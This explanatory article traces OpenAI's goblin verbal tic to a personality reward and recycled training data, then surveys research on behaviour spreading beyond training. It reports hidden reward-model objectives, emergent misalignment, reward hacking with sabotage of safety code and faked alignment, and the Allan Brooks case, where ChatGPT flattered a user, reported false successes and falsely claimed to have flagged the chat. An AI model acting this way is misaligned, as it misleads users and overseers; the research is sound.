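Responses in the Nerdy setting mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. OpenAI reasoned that the mentions would have been spread more evenly if the models had only been reflecting an internet trend. But the figure alone does not show that training was the cause. Any model would probably mention fantasy creatures more often when prompted to be nerdy and playful, and people who choose such a setting may talk about fantasy games more than other users do.

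### What the Nerdy reward favoured

OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train its models to adopt the Nerdy personality, with a reward designed to encourage it. To examine this and other rewards, researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to go through answers that models had written during training. For each task, they compared the scores of answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of answers containing neither word. Keeping the task the same matters because a question about folklore will produce more mentions of goblins than one about tax, and its answers may also be scored differently.

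The Nerdy reward stood out at once. It gave the creature answers higher scores in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit, whereas a reward unrelated to creature words should have done so in near 50 per cent. OpenAI did not say how many datasets it used, but a figure of 76.2 per cent requires at least 21, with creature answers scoring higher in 16. Even with only 21, if the datasets were independent, chance would favour creature answers at least that strongly in only about one in 75 audits.

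So the rewards probably did favour creature metaphors, but the size of the advantage is unknown. The 76.2 per cent figure counts datasets and does not measure how much higher the scores were, and OpenAI mentions "particularly high rewards" for creature metaphors without giving scores. A small advantage could have been enough if the optimisation pressure was high, as it was in the calculations for sycophancy.

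The audit also does not establish that the word itself earned the higher score. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful throughout, and OpenAI had designed the reward to favour playfulness. The company could have separated the two by replacing "goblin" with "bug" in finished answers and scoring both versions, but it reported no such test. Training would make goblins more common either way, because the word only has to covary with the reward. The distinction matters more for the repair, because if playfulness earned the score, a developer who suppresses goblins may soon have to deal with another whimsical word. OpenAI later found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

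Reinforcement learning can amplify only what a model already writes, so the first goblins must have come from somewhere else, most likely pretraining. Commenters on *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that engineers have long blamed mysterious faults on gremlins, and that an early manual for the Unix operating system describes a gnome gathering the characters a user types. OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1, and Gizmodo reports that some users had noticed it for at least a year. The Nerdy reward may therefore have strengthened an existing habit.

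### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

A third of the goblin mentions appeared in responses that did not use the Nerdy personality, although OpenAI had applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out whether the style was transferring, the company tracked how often creature words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions.

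The same relative increase can still leave goblins much rarer without the Nerdy prompt than with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that goblins went from 2 in 100 answers to 6 in 100 with the prompt, and from 2 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000 without it. Both rates tripled, but without the prompt most users would still never see a goblin mentioned. One would expect this pattern if training had raised the odds of creature words by the same factor everywhere, and the prompt had affected only how common they were to begin with.

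This part of the case fits the ambiguity explanation. "Use creature metaphors when the prompt is nerdy" and "use creature metaphors" get the same score if the reward applies only in the nerdy condition. But OpenAI did not report training the same model without the Nerdy reward to check whether goblins still became more common in ordinary answers, so something else in the same training could have raised both rates.

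The case prompted Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) to run an independent experiment, reported in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, on everyday requests whose answers all mentioned a goblin. In one, a user asks for the time in Perth and receives "ancient wisdom of the goblins". Each training run used a single system prompt. The researchers then counted how often the model mentioned goblins under that prompt and under others.

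| Training on goblin answers | Goblins under the training prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| "You are a helpful assistant", Llama | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| A persona prompt (average of three) | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt first, then a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Goblins spread widely when the training prompt was generic and hardly at all when it described a distinctive character. After training under one such description, the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, goblins were about 62 percentage points more common with that sentence than without it. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to a default persona, the helpful assistant that a model presents when it has no special instructions. They think this persona influences the model's behaviour under every other prompt, so training that changes it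 also changes behaviour under those prompts.

Goblins were heavily concentrated in both Zhao's models and ChatGPT, although OpenAI's Nerdy training did spread. Zhao's rates of 63.8 and 0.4 per cent differ by a factor of about 160, and the corresponding factor in ChatGPT was 78. The spread at OpenAI was conspicuous partly because 97.5 per cent of responses came from outside Nerdy, where even a low rate adds up to many goblins. The comparison is loose, because Zhao's models were far smaller than OpenAI's and learned by imitating answers that always contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI's learned from a reward that favoured goblins only some of the time.

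### How goblins returned through the training data

The last row of the table suggests that earlier training matters, and OpenAI thinks that its own models' writing carried the tic from one round of training to the next. The company describes a loop of five steps, in which a rollout is an answer that a model writes during reinforcement learning:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the highly scored answers happen to contain a creature word.
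3. Reinforcement learning makes that word more common in the model's rollouts.
4. Developers use some of the rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).
5. The model trained on those examples produces the word more readily still.

During reinforcement learning, a goblin metaphor earned extra reward only under the Nerdy prompt. In the fourth step, SFT, the model learns to imitate every word of an example, so a goblin in an answer about spreadsheets becomes part of the correct answer. If developers attach a different system prompt to the example, or none, they directly teach the model to use goblin metaphors in conditions that the Nerdy reward never covered. OpenAI did not say how often this happened.

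The growth in goblin metaphors has to come from selection, because a model that copies its examples perfectly uses a word about as often as they do. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's rollouts contain a goblin and the reward doubles this to 2 per cent. SFT on those rollouts would start the next model at roughly 2 per cent, and the same reward would then raise the rate to 4 per cent. If developers removed the reward after the first round but kept the examples, the rate would stay near 2 per cent instead of returning to 1 per cent.

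That would explain why the habit persisted in GPT-5.5. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins mentioned only as often as other users did, retiring the personality would have removed about two thirds of all mentions. But this removed only a prompt and did not change the model's weights. GPT-5.5 had already started training before anyone found the cause, and when OpenAI searched its supervised fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, even when GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses were excluded.

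The search supports the fourth step of the loop, though OpenAI gave no figure more precise than "many". OpenAI did not train a version of GPT-5.5 on cleaned data for comparison, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the increase came from recycled answers and how much from rewards applied during GPT-5.5's own training.

Independent evidence that the habit existed is stronger than the evidence of its cause. According to the LessWrong post, the model-comparison site LM Arena also found the pattern in its traffic. The post's author then spent about an hour trying to provoke goblins in five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, mostly without success. When asked ten times what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins once, and the later models never did. The author took this as evidence against the habit being a side effect of RLHF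 and leaned towards explaining it as a weak state that coding personas sometimes bring out.

OpenAI's explanation appeared soon afterwards and attributed the habit to training after all. The failed attempts still show that GPT-5.5 did not bring up goblins at every opportunity, but they could easily have missed a rarer habit. A model that mentions goblins in one answer in ten has about a 35 per cent chance of not mentioning them in ten answers. Most of the questions also called for a one-word answer, which left no room for a metaphor.

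### The repairs and whether they held

To address the supposed cause in later models, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. These steps came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to that model's prompt in Codex, where employees had noticed the goblins immediately. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which appeared twice in the prompt and bans "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant to the request. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want to keep the creatures.

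It is not known whether the deeper repairs worked, and there seem to be no published counts of creature words for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of any tic in the newest models. The complaints they collected about Astra concern dense wording and repeated explanations, not goblins. The lack of goblin complaints is mildly encouraging, but they chose their sources for relevance and contrast, and users who see an occasional goblin metaphor may no longer bother to report it.

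A new count would also need more care than the original. Wu and colleagues recommend measuring both how many responses contain an expression and how many contain it where it is unnecessary or inappropriate. If 12 in 1,000 answers mention goblins and 9 of those do so needlessly, the rates are 1.2 and 0.9 per cent. OpenAI's published figures cover all mentions. Many users have presumably asked ChatGPT about its goblins since April 2026, so a simple word count could now rise even if the habit had disappeared.

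Zhao's team tested a training penalty meant to stop goblin mentions from spreading to other prompts. While a model learned to mention goblins under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", they penalised any change in how it answered without a system prompt. Goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4 to 4.5 per cent in Qwen and from 50.5 to 6.1 per cent in Llama, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly. A developer could use the same penalty to confine a personality's style without knowing which words to look for. The penalty would not help if later SFT put the rewarded answers back into ordinary conversations.

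### Whether a verbal tic is a drive

Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need". Such a tic is a drive in the broad sense used here, but it is less clear whether it meets the three stricter marks.

The goblin metaphors most clearly meet the criterion of appearing where training did not reward them, because mentions rose even without the Nerdy prompt, and the reward applied only with that prompt. GPT-5.5 is a weaker example than its predecessors because its supervised fine-tuning data contained goblins, so training may have favoured them directly.

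It is harder to judge how well the habit resists instructions. OpenAI stated the ban twice, which might mean that once was not enough, or only that someone assembled the prompt carelessly. The company published no counts from Codex with and without the ban. In the LessWrong test, two questions invited a one-word answer beginning with "g". The five models answered "goblin" 16 times in 100 with no system prompt and 4 times in 100 with the Codex prompt, even though one of the questions told them to ignore it. This hints that an instruction reduces the habit considerably, at least for single-word answers.

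There is little evidence that the goblin habit interfered with the models' tasks. A correct explanation of a software fault is still correct if it calls the fault a little goblin, and OpenAI thought a single goblin metaphor could be charming. One possible exception came when Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn out of keyboard characters. The Decoder thought the result looked much more like a goblin. But that is only one drawing, and a clumsy unicorn could look like a goblin even if the Nerdy reward had no effect on it.

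## Experiments in which training one behaviour produced others

OpenAI worked backwards from its models' goblins to a probable cause. Several research groups have instead trained a model to do one thing and then looked for behaviour that the training examples did not contain, usually with a comparison model that did not get that training. Because these researchers choose the data, they know what training favoured. But they also tend to choose behaviours that seem likely to spread, so their results are better evidence that spread can happen than of how often it does.

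### A model built to please its reward model

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately gave a model an unwanted tendency in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They invented 52 reward-model biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and trained the model on synthetic documents that described these biases as established findings. Then they trained it to exploit most of the biases, but held a few back.

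The model also exploited the held-back biases. It had seen text saying that reward models give these features high scores, but had never been rewarded for producing them. It had apparently learned something closer to "do whatever reward models score highly" than a list of tricks, which would have covered only the rewarded features.

That meets the first mark of a drive, since the behaviour appeared where training had not rewarded it. But the researchers deliberately supplied the false facts, rewarded the model for acting on them and designed the test that would reveal the connection. The experiment shows that a model can combine something it has read with something it was rewarded for, but not that ordinary training produces such an objective.

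The researchers also trained the model not to reveal its objective, so its denials under questioning are poor evidence of how a model without that training would answer. Four teams then investigated it without knowing what was wrong, and three found the objective. One useful method was to have the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AuditBench* that this can bring out knowledge a model has learned to hide only when it speaks as the assistant. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* so that others could study it.

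Odd preferences like the one for chocolate also occur in real reward models. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading public reward model, often favoured responses with redundant spacing or invented content. The reading stage also partly resembles ordinary training, because a model trained on recent web text has probably encountered research reporting that reward models favour agreement. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes the model more agreeable.

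### From insecure code to wider misconduct

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that when asked about other things, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the training data.

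Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce it. Models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes did not show it either, at least in the original tests. The effect depended on both the flaws in the code and what the request implied about why the assistant was writing them.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. The best-known figure, about 20 per cent misaligned answers, comes from eight questions that the researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points this out and uses 240 unfinished sentences instead. One begins with someone betraying the speaker's trust. A large DeepSeek model trained on secure code completed it with the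 speaker ending the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code completed it with the speaker threatening the person with a gun.

Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, where misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points on their sentences and 23.1 points on a test of deception. They also trained 12 open models, each on both secure and insecure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion weights, were significantly worse after insecure code in both training runs. Three more were worse in only one run.

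The researchers also saved copies of the models during fine-tuning and found that misconduct appeared late. At the last checkpoint before it became statistically significant, the models had already learned an average of 93 per cent of the skill of writing insecure code. This suggests that models can learn the task without the wider change, and stopping training at that point is an easy precaution. However, each comparison used 720 answers per model, so a smaller change could have begun earlier without reaching significance.

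Training a harmless behaviour can also produce misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes a model fine-tuned to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but a model trained on popular tastes did not. Screening the training examples for harmful content would not have flagged any of them.

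In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning models to be more sycophantic also made them more sensitive to signs of being tested. The effects of fine-tuning also depend on what a model has already learned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow fine-tuning did more damage on some questions than on others, and that the model's internal activity on each question before fine-tuning partly predicted how much.

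These results are consistent with the ambiguity explanation. The answers containing insecure code fit both "write flawed code" and "be an assistant that doesn't care about its users". Learning either would lower the loss on the training examples, so telling them apart requires questions unrelated to the training task.

### When cheating on tests spreads

Betley's models imitated flawed answers that the researchers gave them. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model in a way closer to how companies train their products. They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, through synthetic documents or hints in the prompt, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to pass the automatic checks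 without solving the problems.

The model's behaviour also became worse in ways the reward did not measure. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for safety research about 12 per cent of the time. Later training with ordinary RLHF made it behave well in chat-like tests, but some of the misconduct persisted when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools.

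Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the spread from cheating to other misconduct with Llama 3.3 70B and 103 coding problems. They measured misconduct with simulated conversations and two office scenarios, in which the model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Misconduct rose as the model began to cheat, but did not rise in training runs where it never learned to cheat. Training on a version of the tasks with the loopholes closed did not produce the misconduct either, so reinforcement learning on code was not the cause by itself.

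Both experiments made cheating easier than usual. Jose and Stastny put hints about cheating in the prompt and made the tests incorrect, so an honest solution had little chance of passing. Real coding tasks contain loopholes too, but they also reward many honest solutions.

### Why permission changed what the models learned

MacDiarmid's team prevented most of the spread from cheating to broader misalignment by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny got the same result with instructions such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Their models cheated, but scored about as well on the misconduct tests as models that had never learned to cheat.

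Inoculation prompting aims to stop a model from picking up an unwanted habit by explicitly asking for that habit during training. Tan and colleagues tested it with a harmless example, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on mathematical answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. The model carried both habits into other conversations. They then trained a new model with "You always speak in Spanish" added to the system prompt of every example. Without that prompt, the new model answered in English, though still often in capitals.

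Their explanation is based on the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a Spanish word a probability of 1 per cent under an ordinary prompt. The loss on that word is 4.61, and gradient descent pushes the model strongly towards Spanish. If the prompt already asks for Spanish, the probability might be 50 per cent and the loss 0.69, so training does less to change how the model behaves under other prompts. The model still gives the capitals a low probability, so it still learns to use them.

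This works only if the prompt describes the behaviour. For insecure code, Tan's team tried a prompt saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors, and a very similarly worded one that did not mention errors. Only the first prevented the wider misconduct. A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) found that prompts that bring out more of an unwanted behaviour before training tend to leave less of it afterwards, as one would expect if surprise drives the learning.

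Permission may also change what cheating implies about the model. If a task forbids cheating, a model that cheats is acting against its developers' wishes, and rewarding it also strengthens other traits associated with defying them. If the developers allow it, the model can cheat and still be obedient. This would explain why training on Betley's educational requests seemed harmless.

The method has not always worked. Golechha and colleagues, whose tests Jose and Stastny adapted, found no measurable benefit from it in the models they studied. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained this way behaved well on ordinary questions but still misbehaved when the system prompt resembled the one from training, even if it had the opposite meaning. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational requests also misbehaved when a question mentioned an educational purpose. The problem was reduced but not eliminated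 when the training answers came from the model itself or included its reasoning.

Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents describing reward hacking as a helpful way to find faults in a test. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged, but this did not predict what it would learn from later training. Once it had learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not been trained on the documents.

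### An internal direction for sycophancy

The experiments so far measured models' answers. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues examined models' activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. If the activations for sycophantic answers differ from those for other answers in a consistent way, researchers can calculate that difference as a direction.

Their method needs only a description of the trait:

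1. An AI model turns the description into pairs of opposing instructions, one asking for sycophancy and one against it, along with a set of questions.
2. The model under study answers every question under both kinds of instruction.
3. Another model scores the answers from 0 to 100 for sycophancy, and the researchers discard those that did not follow the instruction.
4. For each remaining answer, they average the activations over all its tokens at a chosen layer.
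5. They subtract the average for non-sycophantic answers from the average for sycophantic ones.

A persona vector is the difference between a layer's average values for answers that show a trait and for answers that don't. If a layer had only two numbers, and they averaged (3, 5) for sycophantic answers and (1, 5) for the others, the vector would be (2, 0), and only the first number would carry the trait. Real layers have thousands of numbers, and the trait usually involves many of them.

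To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of the vector to its activations as it writes:

new activations = old activations + c · v

The answers become more sycophantic when c is positive and less so when it is negative. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) repeated this on three models of 7 to 14 billion weights in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. Subtracting the vector brought sycophancy below 6 per cent in all three. The vector therefore influences sycophancy rather than merely correlating with it.

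The same vector can help predict how a set of training data will change the model. Chen's team measured how far the activations for each training answer pointed along the vector, then subtracted the same measurement for the answer the model would have written itself. Suppose the training answers average 2.4 along the sycophancy vector and the model's own answers average 1.1. The difference of 1.3 suggests fine-tuning will make the model more sycophantic, while a difference near zero would suggest it won't. The subtraction matters because the model gives flattering answers to some questions even before fine-tuning.

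Fine-tuning sometimes changed a trait even when the training data had no obvious connection with it. Training on flawed mathematical reasoning, for example, made models score higher for evil. The vectors gave an early sign of such changes: after fine-tuning, the shift in a model's activations along a vector correlated with the change in the trait, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97.

Chen's team also proposed adding the sycophancy vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. The idea resembles inoculation, because if the vector already supplies the sycophancy, the weights don't have to change to produce it. In Tang's tests, fine-tuning on sycophantic answers or answers with invented facts raised the corresponding trait to between 89 and 100 per cent. The strongest steering during training reduced sycophancy but did not prevent it, leaving it at 28 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, 60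 per cent in the smaller Qwen model and 76 per cent in the larger one.

Tang and colleagues also found side effects. Llama complied with 61 per cent of a set of harmful requests after training on invented facts, but only 8 per cent after training on sycophantic answers. Steering against invention during training reduced compliance from 61 to 22 per cent, although the model still invented facts almost as often as before. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact values may not hold, but the vector extracted for invention evidently also affected compliance with harmful requests.

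In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from successive stages of OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. A usable direction for sycophancy appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, and vectors from early in pretraining still steered the finished assistant. Human ratings therefore did not create the direction. This does not show that the base model flatters people by default, because a model can represent a flatterer, or a villain in a story, without usually writing like one.

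*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard method for finding persona vectors failed for some traits, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model could be used instead. It concludes that persona vectors are more useful for showing what training has encouraged than for adjusting the model's traits.

### Whether agreement and praise are the same thing inside

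The instructions used to extract a sycophancy vector ask for several behaviours at once, so the vector may not represent a single tendency. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) separated three of these behaviours in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. They used simple arithmetic and facts that the model demonstrably knew. For example, a user might claim that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model might agree or disagree, with or without a compliment.

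The researchers calculated a direction for each behaviour by subtracting averages, then compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. In the early layers of a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, true and false agreement had a cosine of about 0.99. This fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The cosine between praise and each kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 in every layer.

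This means that the model first represents agreement in general, and later distinguishes agreeing with a true claim from agreeing with a false one. The two answers can look the same because both repeat the user's claim. So a model that endorses a false sum may still be able to identify it as false.

Steering along one direction could still change the other behaviours, so Vennemeyer and colleagues tested each direction separately. In the Qwen model, steering false agreement changed its rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the most affected of the other two behaviours changed by 1.0 point. The effects were less separate in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering praise changed it by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9. After removing the directions for two behaviours from the activations, they could still steer the third.

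The results for agreement partly carried over to harder material. In longer conversations where a user pressed a false assumption, steering the model toward false agreement made it give way earlier, while steering it toward true agreement had almost no such effect. But both kinds of steering had similar effects on how often the model reversed its position. The evidence for praise is weaker outside the laboratory, because the researchers inserted the compliments into the answers themselves and did not test naturally occurring flattery.

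Chen's single vector can still work because an average over mixed examples points partly towards each behaviour in the mixture. But subtracting it may reduce agreement with true claims as well as false ones, and a simple sycophancy score would not show this overcorrection.

It also follows that a developer who removes one habit may leave the other. In *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a follow-up by Vennemeyer's group, most of the excessive praise was for the user's work rather than the user personally. A model can exaggerate the quality of an essay without accepting any false claim in it, and tests of factual agreement would not detect this.

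### Sycophancy from data that contains none

All of the models above learned from material that researchers had designed or selected to produce an effect. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, examined the published training of OLMo-3 7B, whose developers had no such purpose. The team asked 1,000 factual questions that the model answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that it admit its mistake. The model abandoned a correct answer 12 per cent of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32 per cent of the time after the next stage of training.

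That stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), an alternative to training a separate reward model. Given pairs of responses, DPO adjusts the assistant's weights to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. For half of the OLMo pairs, the developers had a large model, Qwen3-32B, write the preferred response and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, write the rejected one. They assumed the larger model's answers would be better, and nobody judged the responses individually.

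The larger model's responses are usually better, but that model is also 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to give in when challenged. Training on the pairs rewards any trait more typical of the larger model's responses than of the smaller one's. Blank and colleagues tested this by retraining on those pairs alone, first with the original labels and then with the labels reversed.

| Training of OLMo-3 7B | Correct answers abandoned under challenge |
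|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12% |
| Then DPO on the full preference data | 32% |
| Then DPO preferring the large model's responses | 35% |
| Then DPO preferring the small model's responses | 0.6% |

The prompts and responses were the same in the last two rows, so the direction of the preference must explain the difference. The researchers then made 15 more versions with other pairs of models. The more sycophantic the preferred model was relative to the rejected one, the more sycophantic the student became, and this ratio accounted for about three quarters of the variation.

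The data did not appear to favour giving way to users. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model abandoning a right answer. Preferred responses agreed with users no more often than rejected ones (5.9 per cent against 6.4). When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one just 10.6 per cent of the time. The reward gap that Shapira's team analysed was therefore absent from these examples, or even reversed.

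This is an unusually clear example of the ambiguity explanation. The labels were consistent with both "write better answers" and "write like Qwen3-32B", and the model learned enough of the second to pick up sycophancy without having seen it. It is unknown how training on responses that aren't sycophantic produces this habit. Blank and colleagues used the model's activations to find the examples most responsible and removed up to 60,000 of them, but sycophancy hardly fell. The influence seems to be spread across the whole dataset, so a developer can't fix the problem just by deleting the bad examples.

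The finding appears to conflict with Moskvoretskii's work on the same model, in which DPO weakened the effect of the sycophancy vector. But that experiment measured how far a vector could change the model's behaviour, while Blank's team counted how often the model gave in without a vector applied. Vennemeyer's results suggest that "sycophancy" in a general description and giving in when challenged may also be partly separate behaviours, which could help explain the difference.

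This increase in sycophancy may be fairly easy to remedy. For most of the remaining pairs, OLMo's developers had a judge model pick the better response from a pool of responses by many models. DPO on pairs of this kind increased sycophancy less than half as much. Another open assistant, Tülu 3, used only such pairs and became slightly less sycophantic during DPO. When the researchers replaced its pairs with responses from the large and small Qwen models, its rate of sycophancy more than doubled. However, all the trained models had 7 or 8 billion weights, and the test covered only factual questions.

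### From laboratory models to products

In commercial training, unlike in most of these experiments, any bad examples are mixed with many more good ones. On standard tests, this mixing suppresses the effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but the rate was 22.3 per cent when the system prompt asked it to format its answers like code.

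Recipes produced a similar result. A model trained on a mixture containing poisonous fish dishes answered normally when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but when the user was on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Further training on 10,000 good conversations did not fully remove the effect of training on insecure code either. In a product, a fault that spreads from bad training data could therefore appear only in conversations resembling that data, where a general test would miss it.

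Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment for flattery. Such an experiment could show whether a model that passes the standard tests still flatters people when a conversation resembles its training data.

Researchers who implant a behaviour in a model also need to check that the implant worked. The AuditBench project trained models to have 14 hidden habits, including flattery and deference to users, and reported that every version of Llama 3.3 70B showed its habit more strongly than the original model. But *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 of the smaller Qwen versions against stricter criteria, fixed in advance, and only 7 passed. To pass, a version had to show its habit on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than a Qwen model not trained to have it.

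Two of these results provide most of the evidence about products. MacDiarmid's team used coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, and Blank's team used the actual data of a released assistant. In both, a model acquired misconduct or sycophancy that its reward or preference data did not directly teach. Neither shows how GPT-4o came to flatter its users. Blank's team could trace OLMo's habit to one stage and reverse it only because its developers had published the data and copies of the model from before and after that stage. OpenAI and Anthropic have published nothing comparable for ChatGPT or Claude.

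## Chatbots that encourage delusions they say should not be encouraged

Flattery can do the most harm to someone who is losing touch with reality. In 2025, journalists and doctors described a growing number of people who developed delusions (false beliefs held firmly against strong evidence) during long conversations with chatbots. The press calls this "AI psychosis", though doctors do not recognise it as a diagnosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses "AI-associated psychosis" instead, because nobody has yet established that chatbots are the cause.

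### Allan Brooks and his formula

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter from outside Toronto, had no history of mental illness. He gave the New York Times his entire ChatGPT history, and DT Next republished the newspaper's August 2025 report as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

On 6 May 2025, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi after his eight-year-old son showed him a video about it. The conversation moved on to physics, and he said that current methods seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, sees this as the point where the answers changed from fairly straightforward and accurate to flattering.

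Brooks had not graduated from high school and was sceptical of the praise. About eight hours after his first question, he asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy". He asked for reality checks like this more than 50 times in three weeks, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. In one request quoted by Futurism, he told it to "be honest". The flattery therefore continued despite an instruction against it, which is one of the stricter tests for a drive.

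ChatGPT then told Brooks that his idea, which they named "chronoarithmics", could help with logistics, astronomy and cryptography. When he wanted proof, it wrote programs to break the encryption that protects global payments. The programs made little progress, but ChatGPT reported success. Such a success would have put the world's computer security in danger, so ChatGPT urged him to warn people and drafted messages to security professionals and government agencies. Only one mathematician replied, and he asked for proof. ChatGPT attributed the others' silence to the seriousness of the findings, and later wrote that surveillance by a national security agency was "now probable".

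Brooks spent 300 hours on the conversation in 21 days, an average of more than 14 hours a day. He wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. He was skipping meals and sleeping little. The newspaper asked the mathematician Terence Tao to assess the work, and he found that it mixed up the technical and informal meanings of the same words.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, also studied the transcript later. Nolan (2025) reports in *“AI妄想症”正在蔓延,聊天机器人开始忽悠用户* ("AI delusions are spreading, and chatbots have begun to fool users") that Adler found ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI.

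### The same claims in a new conversation

Another chatbot helped Brooks recover. Near the end of May he asked ChatGPT again whether the whole thing could be a hallucination, and it answered, "The work is sound." He then described the discoveries to Google's Gemini, which he used at work. Gemini put the chance that they were real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)" and explained that language models can produce convincing but false narratives. Brooks confronted ChatGPT with this, and it conceded after a long exchange.

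The journalists then tested whether other chatbots would have done better partway through the same conversation. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts of fewer than 20 messages, ending with one from Brooks, and had each model write the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever the excerpt began. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed with the conversation and had not eaten that day, both models confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

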